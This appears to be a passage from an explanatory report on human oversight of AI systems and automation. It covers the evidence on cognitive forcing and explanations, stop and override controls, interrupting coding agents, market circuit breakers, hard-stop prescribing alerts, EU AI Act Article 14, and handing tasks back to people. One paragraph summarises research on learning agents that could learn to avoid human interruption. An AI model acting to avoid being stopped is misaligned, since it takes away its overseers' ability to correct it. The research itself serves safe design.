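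### Tests with language models

The clearest positive result comes from a university data science course. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had students write a short proposal for a data analysis, then gave each of them eight GPT-4.1 suggestions for improving it. Four of the suggestions were deliberately flawed. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. Some students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while others also had to write a justification.

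In the main comparison of 129 students, those who only made a choice accepted 65 per cent of the flawed suggestions, and those who wrote justifications accepted 41 per cent. Writing justifications didn't make students less likely to accept sound suggestions, since those who did so accepted 86 per cent of them, compared with 81 per cent in the other group. This is a better result than in the experiment on meals, where the gain on bad advice came with a loss on good advice. But every student had drafted a proposal before seeing any suggestions, so the study can't show how much the drafting contributed.

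Prompts about an AI system's plan had less certain effects. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

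Participants who were asked about assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than those who were asked the what-if question. The paper's summary therefore recommends the assumptions prompt as the most effective at reducing overreliance. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the assumptions prompt may have helped a little, the what-if prompt may have done a little harm, or both.

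A further analysis that adjusts for differences between participants contradicts the raw scores in two ways. The group given the assumptions prompt had the highest raw scores, but in the adjusted analysis the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with that prompt as with no prompt. People also did worse on tasks with planted errors in the raw scores, but better in the adjusted analysis. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had coded accuracy the wrong way round, in which case the prompt did help, but the published results don't settle whether it did.

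*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings about manipulative conversations with AI systems. Participants followed the AI's steering in 71.7 per cent of cases without warnings, and in 53.7 per cent when they received a warning at the relevant moment without cognitive forcing. In one scenario, half of the unwarned participants chose a more expensive hotel with a lower rating, compared with 13 per cent of those who received this warning. No other version, including warnings combined with cognitive forcing, reduced compliance significantly. This counts against the assumption that adding a step for reflection always helps. It doesn't show that forcing weakened the warnings, because the significant differences were with the unwarned group and not between types of warning.

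None of these three studies repeats the 2021 experiment exactly, so the mixed results don't refute it. The results plausibly differ because people had to think about different things. Tao and colleagues' students had to give a reason for each decision about a proposal they had just written. Ghosh and colleagues' participants answered general questions about someone else's task. These questions had no right or wrong answers, so participants could answer them thoughtfully and still miss the planted error.

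### When a first answer doesn't help

Some people can't form a useful view of their own. In the experiment on meals, people without AI made the best complete choice only 17 per cent of the time, so a first answer was usually wrong. When the AI was wrong, people made their own mistakes in about a quarter of the choices of which ingredient to remove, and forcing didn't change that share. Tao and colleagues also found gaps in subject knowledge in the students' justifications. A student who has never heard of a theory can't easily tell that the AI has misapplied it, however long they think. Similarly, a developer who doesn't know that tax can be calculated in two ways would type in "22 cents" because that is the figure in the test, and the agent's diagnosis would seem to confirm it.

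Giving a first answer can also make people defend it. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people can resist unsolicited advice when it contradicts their initial idea. In their own study, people with forcing designs seem to have rejected more good advice, which is consistent with this, but only one of the three designs required a first answer. Asking for a provisional answer and for the evidence that would change it might keep revision from feeling like a defeat. Tao and colleagues' students showed no extra resistance to sound suggestions, but they hadn't taken a position on any suggestion before reading it.

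The third problem is that people can learn to enter anything that gets them past the screen. Many of the students' justifications were superficial, even in a single class with only eight suggestions. A developer who has to justify 50 approvals a day would probably soon type "looks fine" each time. The experiment on meals took about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether the effect of forcing would last for months. According to Tao and colleagues, news media have reported that some instructors in Australia require students to write 50 to 75 words justifying each AI output they accept or reject. A minimum length makes a token answer slower to write, but a student could ask a chatbot to write it.

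Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strictest forms only where they are likely to improve the decision substantially. This would limit the annoyance and the habit of giving token answers. But someone has to predict which cases those are, and the machine's uncertainty is only a partial guide, because a system can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low. At the shop, a simple rule might be enough, such as asking for a first answer whenever a change affects what customers pay.

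### What users prefer

Users' ratings are a poor way to choose between these designs. Ghosh and colleagues' participants found the what-if prompt more helpful than the assumptions prompt, even though, on the raw results, people who used it accepted more faulty work.

Professionals can also prefer advice that leaves them less to work out. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), some physicians saw a recommended treatment, while others saw several options to consider or a list of options to avoid. Of the 158 who left written comments, 23 said they would rather see what to do than what not to do. Seven wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and five of them had seen a recommended treatment. One said it felt as though someone was watching and judging the decision. A direct recommendation can therefore prompt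 some people to think, particularly when they disagree with it, though seven comments are too few to show how often this happens.

### Whether explanations are enough

A simpler alternative, with no delay or extra form, is to have the machine explain its answer. People can then spot flaws in the reasoning and reject the answer, but only if they examine the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people often treat the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence. In their experiment, people who saw the explanation immediately still followed wrong advice 64 per cent of the time.

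The best test in real work took place at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 72 experts and 156 community screeners assess 48 submissions to a health equity challenge and decide which were good enough for the next round. Some screeners worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each submission, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

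Screeners who saw AI recommendations, with or without rationales, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission than screeners who had no AI help. On subjective criteria, they followed recommendations with rationales 12 percentage points more often than those without, but rationales made no significant difference on objective criteria. The AI influenced experts in much the same way as non-experts.

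Greater compliance would be welcome if the recommendations were good enough, so it matters whether the decisions improved. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later report on the experiment covering 3,002 decisions, found that both kinds of AI help led to better decisions than screening without AI. Rationales increased compliance but did not improve quality any further. However, Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the newest version of the report as finding that plain recommendations improved decisions and recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales led screeners to reject more submissions that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

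The versions therefore differ on whether recommendations with rationales were better than no AI. In every version, the rationales made people more compliant but did not lead to better decisions than plain recommendations. The newest version counts departures from the panel's judgement as errors. This is a limitation because a panel can reject a good idea, and nobody yet knows which ventures will succeed.

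According to the newest version, the rationales replaced independent checking with persuasive text. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a small study, provides more direct evidence of something similar. Participants welcomed explanations, and several said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. Eye tracking showed that their attention moved from the shift plan they were supposed to be judging to the explanation. The explanations didn't significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they were.

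Other results are mixed, but none shows a large benefit. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely somewhat more on AI predictions without substantially changing their accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 per cent, which amounted to 2 to 4 percentage points, but it warns against reading this as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

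A written rationale is a weak check on a recommendation because both come from the same source. A language model that wrongly blames the rounding function can also write a fluent paragraph about rounding that fits the proposed edit. Lane and colleagues describe such rationales as plausible narratives rather than insight into how the model reached its answer. In *Innovating with Generative AI*, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) recommend withholding rationales during screening. They also suggest having an AI make the strongest case for an idea before anyone scores it. This might counter a panel's bias against unusual ideas, but people would again see the machine's argument before forming their own judgement.

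A reason is more useful when the reader can check it elsewhere. "The tax authority requires rounding on each item", with a link to the rule, gives the developer a quick way to check whether the agent is right. The MIT Solve data offer some support for this. Screeners who clicked more while considering a recommendation to fail a submission on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially when it came with a rationale. They may have clicked more because they already had doubts, so the pattern doesn't show that the rationale caused the scrutiny.

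Explanations and cognitive forcing can also be combined. When participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study answered first, they could then compare the AI's explanation with their own reasoning. At the shop, the developer would write down how the tax should be calculated before reading the agent's account of the rounding bug. If the developer wrote "10 per cent of the order total", the mismatch with the test would be visible before the agent changed any code.

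## Stopping or overriding a running system

If nobody writes down the tax rule in advance, the developer may not notice the mistake until the agent is already rewriting invoices. Suppose the shop has 4,000 stored orders and the agent changes 20 of them a second. After a minute, the developer sees that a customer's tax has gone up for no good reason. The developer takes ten seconds to decide and press stop, and the agent takes another five to finish its current command, by which time it has changed 1,500 orders.

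### What each control leaves in place

Pressing stop interrupted the agent. The developer could also override the agent's decision, undo its changes or shut it down, and each of these actions leaves the system in a different state.

| Control | What it ends or changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt | The action in progress | The 1,500 changed orders, the conversation and the agent's plan |
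| Override | One decision, such as how to calculate the tax | The running agent, and every change it made under the old decision |
| Undo | Changes the agent has already made | The conversation and the plan, which may produce the same changes again |
| Shut down | The agent's process | The 1,500 changed orders and anything saved to disk, but not work held only in memory |

None of these controls can recall an e-mail that the agent has already sent to a customer. If the developer restores the old orders while the agent is still running, the agent may find the old figures and change them again. It is safer to interrupt the agent first, then undo its changes and correct the tax rule before letting it continue.

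### What a usable stop needs

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents the safety features of deployed agents, including emergency stop controls. But a stop control is useful only if the person can notice a reason to stop and has the time and authority to do so, and if the system has a safe state to halt in and a way to resume or undo its work.

The developer at the shop was lucky to look at the right order. Twenty changes a second scroll past too quickly to read, and hardly any look wrong on their own. A running count of customers whose tax has risen would be easier to notice, especially if the developer expected the fix to affect only a few.

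Most of the 1,500 changes happened before the developer noticed anything. If the agent worked at two orders a second, it would change only 150 orders with the same delay, but the whole job would take 33 minutes instead of just over three. If the agent changed 20 orders and then waited, the damage would be limited to those 20, provided the developer read them.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes several measures of such a handoff, including how long the person takes to acknowledge it, how long they take to gain competent control, and what the agent does during the delay. The last is probably the most useful for judging a stop control, since a slow response matters little if the agent is only reading files.

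People also need to know that they may stop the system. Thomas Herrmann points out in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that many employees will dare to reject an AI system's result only if their organisation protects or encourages such decisions. He wants managers to set rules for who can intervene and under what conditions, and to inform everyone an intervention might affect. A developer who expects a reprimand for delaying a release has little authority to use a stop button.

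Stopping a system partway through a task can be dangerous. At the shop, the interruption leaves 1,500 orders with tax calculated one way and 2,500 another, so the accounts no longer agree. Programmers can avoid this with a database transaction, a group of changes that the database applies either completely or not at all. If the agent makes all its changes in one transaction, stopping it halfway leaves every order as it was. A car on a motorway has no equivalent, because it keeps moving when its automated steering is switched off, and someone has to steer at once.

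### Intervening without shutting down

If restarting a system is slow and awkward, people may put up with its mistakes or work around it instead of stopping it. Herrmann therefore wants systems to offer an option between a full shutdown and letting the process run. He defines an intervention as a change to the system's behaviour for a limited time or a single case, after which the system returns to its usual settings. A reconfiguration changes how the system works from then on. On an office coffee machine, turning a knob to get more water in one cup is an intervention, while changing the amount for everyone's coffee is a reconfiguration.

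One of Herrmann's examples is emergency braking in trucks. A car joining the motorway close in front of a truck can make the system brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off near motorway entrances and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the system for a set time and signals when it is active again. If drivers press the button at every entrance, the manufacturer should change how the system behaves there.

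He orders interventions by how much planning they demand:

1. Suspend the process and resume it later, for example by holding back a warehouse order until a storm has passed.
2. Take over control for a while, or change one decision.
3. Change the data, thresholds or rules for the current case.
4. Make such a change as an experiment and watch what happens.
5. Change how the system handles certain cases for a period in the future.
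6. Intervene in several connected processes and take account of the side effects.

Herrmann lists requirements for an interface that supports these interventions. It should give people the information they need to decide whether to intervene, and show the likely effects. People should be able to reach the controls quickly, end an intervention quickly and reverse its effects. Everyone affected should be able to see when an intervention begins and ends. The system should record each intervention, preferably with the person's reason, so that others can later judge whether it was right. People should also be able to intervene in what the system senses, decides or does, depending on where the problem lies.

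These requirements are sensible, but Herrmann acknowledges that they don't come from empirical studies. No complete interface of this kind exists yet, and the situations that call for one are rare and hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

The automatic return to normal is also a risk when the problem is a mistake in the system's own reasoning. If the agent at the shop resumed after ten minutes, it would go on calculating the tax in the same way. When someone stops a system because its reasoning seems wrong, it should stay stopped until a person restarts it. Automatic return suits temporary problems outside the system, such as children walking past a car that is parking itself.

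Herrmann also suggests using records of interventions to retrain machine-learning systems, but a system might then learn to avoid interruptions as well as mistakes. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) for reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. In their example, a robot earns more by fetching boxes from outside than by sorting boxes indoors, but when it rains, people switch it off and carry it back in. The lost rewards could teach it to stay indoors even on dry days. Q-learning, a common method, avoids this because it values each action as if the best available action will follow, even when an interruption forces a different one. A related method called Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, so interruptions can distort what it learns, although Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change fixes this. Their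 proofs assume that the system keeps exploring and that an interruption only changes which action it takes, and they don't automatically apply to language models trained in other ways.

### Who stops an agent, and when

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced Claude Code users both approve automatically and interrupt more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with about 9 per cent for more experienced users.

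Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy as users gain experience, from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but new users can reject a bad action at an approval prompt instead of interrupting, so the total number of corrections may not have risen. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and that the product's default settings push new users towards approving each action. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to continue, so they may have worked differently from the start.

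The rate of interruption doesn't measure how well people oversee the agent. For that, researchers would need to know which turns contained mistakes and whether users interrupted those turns in time. Half of all turns lasted about 45 seconds or less, which leaves little time to spot a problem.

Most interruptions seem to be attempts to steer the agent. Anthropic had Claude group the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Similarly, 65 per cent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky command. For most of these purposes, a control that keeps the conversation and accepts a correction is more useful than one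 that shuts the agent down.

An agent can also stop by itself to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches. However, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which studied almost 18,000 sessions logged by open-source developers, found that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. About 69 per cent of these data came from Claude Code, so the choice of product alone doesn't explain the difference. The results may differ because these developers had chosen to log their sessions publicly, or because the two studies counted questions differently.

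Users in this second study interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns, but in 45.7 per cent they objected after the agent had finished, often with a correction or a report that something had failed. Waiting is reasonable when the agent is editing a copy of the code, since the developer can discard the result, but it would be a poor habit when the agent is handling live customer orders. Interrupting too early can also be wasteful. In the 50 sessions with the lowest ratings for success, Baumann and colleagues often found that the user had ended the session before the agent produced anything useful, though the user may still have been right to stop it.

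Drivers often step in before anything has gone wrong. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems about when they switched them off. Anticipated failure came up 138 times, compared with 22 mentions of unnatural driving and 28 of passengers' discomfort. These numbers count pairs of keywords found close together in the transcripts, so they are only a rough guide to which reasons mattered most. Drivers can anticipate a failure because they see the junction or roadworks that the car is about to reach. Developers usually find it harder to see what an agent will do next, which is a good reason to display its next few steps while it works.

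### When people take over too late

An experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, suggests that the timing of an intervention affects how much it helps. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on the experiment, which covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. For the first two weeks of August 2024, people handled every chat. For the next 17 days, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent that answered standard questions, while still handling other chats themselves. The other 345 worked without the agent.

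Workers could take over a chat from the agent at any time. An algorithm also passed them chats when it detected a problem the agent couldn't handle or a frustrated customer. Wang and colleagues compared each agent-started chat with a similar one that a worker in the other group handled from start to finish.

| How the chat went | Chats | Duration | Customers who returned with the same issue within a week | Rating out of five |
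|---|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm detected a technical problem | 4,879 | 19.1% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| The algorithm detected frustration | 954 | 40.8% longer | 6 percentage points more | 0.93 lower |
| The worker stepped in first | 1,362 | 9.5% longer | 3.2 percentage points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| Nobody stepped in | 3,874 | 64.6% shorter | No clear difference | 0.86 lower |

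Workers could rescue chats with technical problems, though this took extra time. They did much worse when they took over after the algorithm had detected frustration, which usually happened late in the conversation. In these chats, they replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and did less to find out what was wrong, although they showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers made less effort because they saw little chance of repairing the conversation.

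The experiment randomized which workers used the agent, but not when they took over from it. A customer who became angry with the agent might have become angry with a person too, and matching chats by topic, customer and worker can't fully account for this. Workers may also have stepped in early on chats they thought they could save. The evidence that earlier intervention improves results is therefore only suggestive.

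The ratings should also be interpreted cautiously because customers rated only 17 per cent of chats. Compared with similar human chats, ratings were lower by almost as much when nobody stepped in as when the algorithm detected frustration. Much of the gap may therefore reflect how customers felt about talking to the agent, regardless of what the worker did later. The rise in repeat contacts is better evidence that late takeovers failed to solve the problem.

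Pay may also have contributed. Workers' pay included a quality bonus for chats they handled themselves, but for chats suitable for the agent, Wang and colleagues describe only a payment per chat. A worker facing an angry customer would have had little financial reason to spend longer on the chat. Pay can't explain the whole pattern, because the same payment applied to technical problems, where workers made more effort.

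Alerting workers sooner, perhaps when a customer first repeats a question, would draw them into some chats that don't need them, since more than a third of the agent's chats ended without anyone stepping in. Workers handled about three chats at once on average, so each unnecessary alert would take attention from other customers. With the time the agent saved, workers switched away less often from the chats it could not handle, and ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points. Workers who only supervised might intervene more quickly, but Wang and colleagues warn that they could lose skill and become exhausted by a stream of frustrated customers.

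### Automatic halts in stock markets

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move by a set amount, so that stopping doesn't depend on a person who might be busy or reluctant. In the United States, trading in all shares halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of a normal trading day.

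American exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading, after the crash of October 1987. A halt is meant to give people time to absorb news, check what they own, arrange funds and find buyers. They can also cancel or change their orders, including those placed by trading software, so the halt is a break point for them even though no person triggers it.

Traders can see a circuit breaker's threshold coming, so someone who wants to sell and fears having to wait until the next day has a reason to sell before the halt. This pushes prices closer to the threshold and gives others the same reason to hurry. Economists call this the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) shows in a theoretical model that a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues,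 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which investors who have borrowed to buy shares reduce their holdings as a halt approaches, because they won't be able to adjust them during it.

Evidence from real markets is mixed, and much of it concerns daily price limits on individual shares instead of market-wide halts. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange accelerated towards the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this at the lower limit. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no such magnet effect on the Spanish exchange, where reaching a limit leads to a short auction and then normal trading. Traders may have less reason to rush when the halt is brief and they know how it will end.

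China's experience in January 2016 is the hardest case for circuit breakers. New rules halted trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index moved by 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day when it moved by 7 per cent. The index fell through both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the rules. On 7 January, it fell by 5 per cent within 15 minutes of opening. About two minutes after trading resumed, the loss reached 7 per cent and the market closed for the day. Regulators suspended the system that evening and said it had produced a magnet effect.

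The circuit breaker probably didn't start the decline. Investors were already worried about weak manufacturing figures, a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The Shanghai Composite index also lost more than 5 per cent on 11 January, when the circuit breaker was no longer in force. But the magnet effect would predict the rush to sell after trading resumed on 7 January, since sellers knew that another small fall would halt trading until the next day.

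The two Chinese thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart, compared with 6 points between the first two American ones. In March 2020, American trading halted four times after falls of 7 per cent, and the market did not fall 13 per cent on any of those days. The two markets differ in too many ways for this to prove that the wider gap was the reason, but it makes sense to leave room for recovery between a short halt and a long one. The same concern could apply to a coding agent that stops at a spending limit, because a developer who can't resume until the next day may hurry to approve unfinished work before the limit.

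### When the machine stops the person

A system can also override a person. Herrmann allows for a system that ends a person's intervention when the intervention could lead to danger, and hospitals already use software that blocks a doctor's decision. One randomised trial shows that such a block can do what it was designed to do and still be unsafe.

In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues published a trial of an alert about combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Together, the drugs can cause dangerous bleeding. The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to one of two alerts. According to HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*, one group saw a warning that was easy to override, while the other could not continue with the prescription without calling the pharmacy. Strom and colleagues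 called the second alert a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians could still proceed after calling.

After 57.2 per cent of the 194 stricter alerts, the clinician didn't order the drug again within ten minutes, which the researchers counted as a success. The success rate for the 148 ordinary alerts was 13.5 per cent. But the university's review board ended the trial after about six months because four patients in the stricter group hadn't received one of the drugs when they needed it. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*.

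Accounts differ on whether this harmed patients. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, said none of the four came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying the alert "actually hurt people". Even if all four recovered fully, the board had good reason to worry about patients waiting days for treatment they needed.

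The success rate counts any abandoned order as a good result, including one that the patient needed. If the stricter alert had only matched the ordinary alert's success rate, about 85 fewer clinicians' responses would have counted as successes. There was one known delay for every 21 of these additional successes. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how many of the 85 orders would have caused serious bleeding, which the success rate doesn't measure.

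The trial also doesn't show that prescribing alerts are harmful in general. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. Alerts are most dangerous when the software doesn't account for exceptions to a rule and the person who recognizes an exception can't override the alert quickly enough. A faster override for urgent cases, which required the doctor to give a reason and immediately notified a pharmacist, might have kept some of the benefit without the delays, but it would also have made the alert easier to dismiss.

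### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act will soon require that people be able to stop or override high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and credit decisions, as well as AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices. A coding agent at an online shop would not normally count as high-risk.

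The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to decide not to use it, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Article 26 separately requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

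These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but an amending law entered into force that July and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, July 2026).

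Article 14 mostly requires that people be able to intervene, without requiring them to approve every action. Anthropic favours this general approach and argues that compulsory approval of each action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but its argument is consistent with the evidence on approval fatigue. However, Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly a person must be able to notice a problem or stop the system, so a provider could install a working stop button that nobody can press in time. The requirement for effective oversight should rule this out, but regulators and courts will have to decide how much time is enough.

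## Returning control to the person and clearing the machine's history

Stopping an agent leaves most of the loop as it was. The agent still has its conversation and its plan, and the developer still believes the rounding function is at fault. If they continue from there, they may well repeat the mistake. A reset is meant to prevent this by returning one or both of them to an earlier or neutral state.

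At the shop, the developer might restore the old orders, discard the agent's edits and open a new session, which leaves the agent with no record of the earlier exchange. But the developer then types, "The checkout test is a cent out because of a rounding bug. Please fix it." The new session begins with the same wrong diagnosis, and the agent will probably make a similar edit. This is only half a reset, because the developer still believes the old diagnosis.

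The opposite mistake, giving the person a break without clearing the machine's history, is just as easy to make. The developer could take a day off and come back with an open mind, but return to the old session, where every reply still builds on the phrase "rounding bug".

| Who is reset | At the shop | What the reset leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| The person | The developer works on the next failing test by hand for a while | The agent's conversation, notes and edits |
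| The machine | The developer restores the files and opens a new session | The developer's diagnosis |
| Both | A colleague who hasn't seen the exchange opens a new session with the original files | The model's general tendencies, and any mistake in the test itself |

### Ten minutes of manual work

The best-studied reset for the person is to hand back a task the machine has been doing. Researchers call automation adaptive if it changes who does a task during the work, and static if it keeps the same division of work throughout.

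Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a short return to manual control makes people better at monitoring afterwards. In a task much like that of the 1993 experiment on complacency, participants spent three 30-minute sessions trying to catch the engine malfunctions that an automatic routine missed. In the middle of the second session, some took over the engine task for ten minutes and then gave it back to the routine. For a control group, the task stayed automated throughout.

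All groups caught few of the routine's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, the groups that had taken over caught significantly more failures than the control group during the remaining automated periods, including the whole third session.

*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993) contains two papers with figures for what appears to be an early version of this experiment. In one, 18 non-pilots caught about 35 per cent of failures beforehand, and those who had the manual period caught about 62 per cent afterwards. People in a related experiment caught about 75 per cent when they did the engine task by hand. Ten minutes of manual work, or 11 per cent of the total time, therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap. Experienced pilots caught more failures to begin with but also improved after a manual period.

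In the other paper, the groups that had taken over caught about 60 per cent of failures in the first ten minutes after the return to automation, compared with about 30 per cent in the control group, but the difference then shrank. In a further experiment, people had two manual periods instead of one, and they continued to detect failures better than they had before the first. The researchers suggest that repeated returns to manual control could prevent the decline indefinitely, but two returns in one or two laboratory sessions aren't enough to establish that.

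It is also unclear why the manual period helped. Participants may have regained a sense of what a malfunction looks like, learned how often malfunctions occur, or just benefited from a change in a monotonous job. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the control group had no change at all. Adding a group that rested for the same ten minutes would help. If rest worked equally well, there would be no need to take the task away from the machine.

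A developer could copy the procedure by checking every few changes for faults without the agent's report or tests. No study described here has tried this with coding agents. Failures were frequent in the flight simulation, so participants could soon use their renewed attention, but a developer might wait days for the agent's next serious mistake. The effect also weakened within the hour, so such short returns of control help with lapsed attention but probably do little for skills that have faded over months.

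### When to hand the task back

A designer can schedule the return of control for everyone or trigger it when someone performs badly. In the 1996 experiment, one group took over at the set time regardless of performance, and another took over only if their monitoring had fallen below a criterion. Both methods improved detection.

This doesn't show that the choice is unimportant. In one of the papers that Morrison collected, the criterion was 57 per cent, while participants were catching about 35 per cent on average. Most people in the performance-triggered group must have fallen short and so got the same ten minutes at the same time as the scheduled group. A fairer comparison would need people whose performance varied enough that some met the criterion and others didn't.

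In *Teaming With Technology*, a meta-analysis, Johnson (2025) pooled 35 experiments on adaptive automation published since 2000. The results seem to favour other triggers. They are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Average benefit of adaptive automation (*g*) | 95 per cent confidence interval |
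|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

Johnson reports the largest gains from systems that responded to the person's state, such as signs of overload, and smaller gains from those that responded to events. Performance-based triggers had the smallest and least consistent effects, possibly because people experience them as a punishment. In some studies, operators worried about losing control whenever they made a slip.

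These numbers are best treated as rough. All three confidence intervals have exactly the same width, which would be a surprising coincidence for outcomes measured in different ways by different sets of studies. The paper also lacks the promised statistics on how much the studies disagreed and has no figures for the comparison of triggers.

Adaptive automation can move work in either direction. Many of Johnson's examples concern machines that take work from an overloaded person, such as someone supervising several drones, rather than machines that give work back to a person who has stopped paying attention. The averages combine the two, and they also combine comparisons with static automation and with fully manual work. They support changing the division of labour during a task in general, but provide little evidence on whether a ten-minute return to manual control is worthwhile.

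Designers also choose whether the person can refuse to hand over a task. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 24 US Army aviators who handled several tasks at once in a simulation. When a model of their workload indicated they needed help, the system either let them decide whether to hand over a task or took it from them. When the handover was voluntary, the aviators kept a better understanding of the situation and their reliance on the automation was better calibrated.

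The experiment also varied how much the system displayed about its state and reasons. The fuller display increased workload and reduced comprehension, although Johnson recommends showing people why control is changing. A voluntary handover with the plainer display worked best. The study tested 24 people in one busy simulation, so it doesn't refute Johnson's advice, but it suggests that an explanation can take more attention than it saves when the person already has several things to watch.

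Vogl and colleagues studied people giving tasks to a machine. Voluntary handovers may work less well for returning tasks to people, because a complacent developer sees no reason to take a task back and may never do so. One compromise would be to require developers to take the task back but let them choose when, such as any ten minutes in the next hour. This would preserve some choice without relying on developers to notice their own inattention.

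### The cost of taking over

Handing back control can cause errors because the person may not be ready. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, measured how well people take over when automation fails. They had 204 students direct simulated air traffic for three half-hour periods. The students' main job was to prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft would come too close together.

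Half of the students had a system that resolved conflicts automatically by sending one aircraft to a higher altitude. The other half had a system that only highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to judge whether they would conflict and then act. Both systems handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six. The screen showed no alert for a miss, so the students had to notice it themselves.

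Students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed. They resolved about as many of them, and the difference in accuracy could have been due to chance. That delay may matter little in code review, but it matters a great deal when two aircraft are converging. However, students with the less automated system intervened more often when there was no conflict.

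Everyone in the experiment worked with some automation once the main task began, so the 12.1 seconds is the extra time lost with more automation compared with less, not the total time lost to having any automation.

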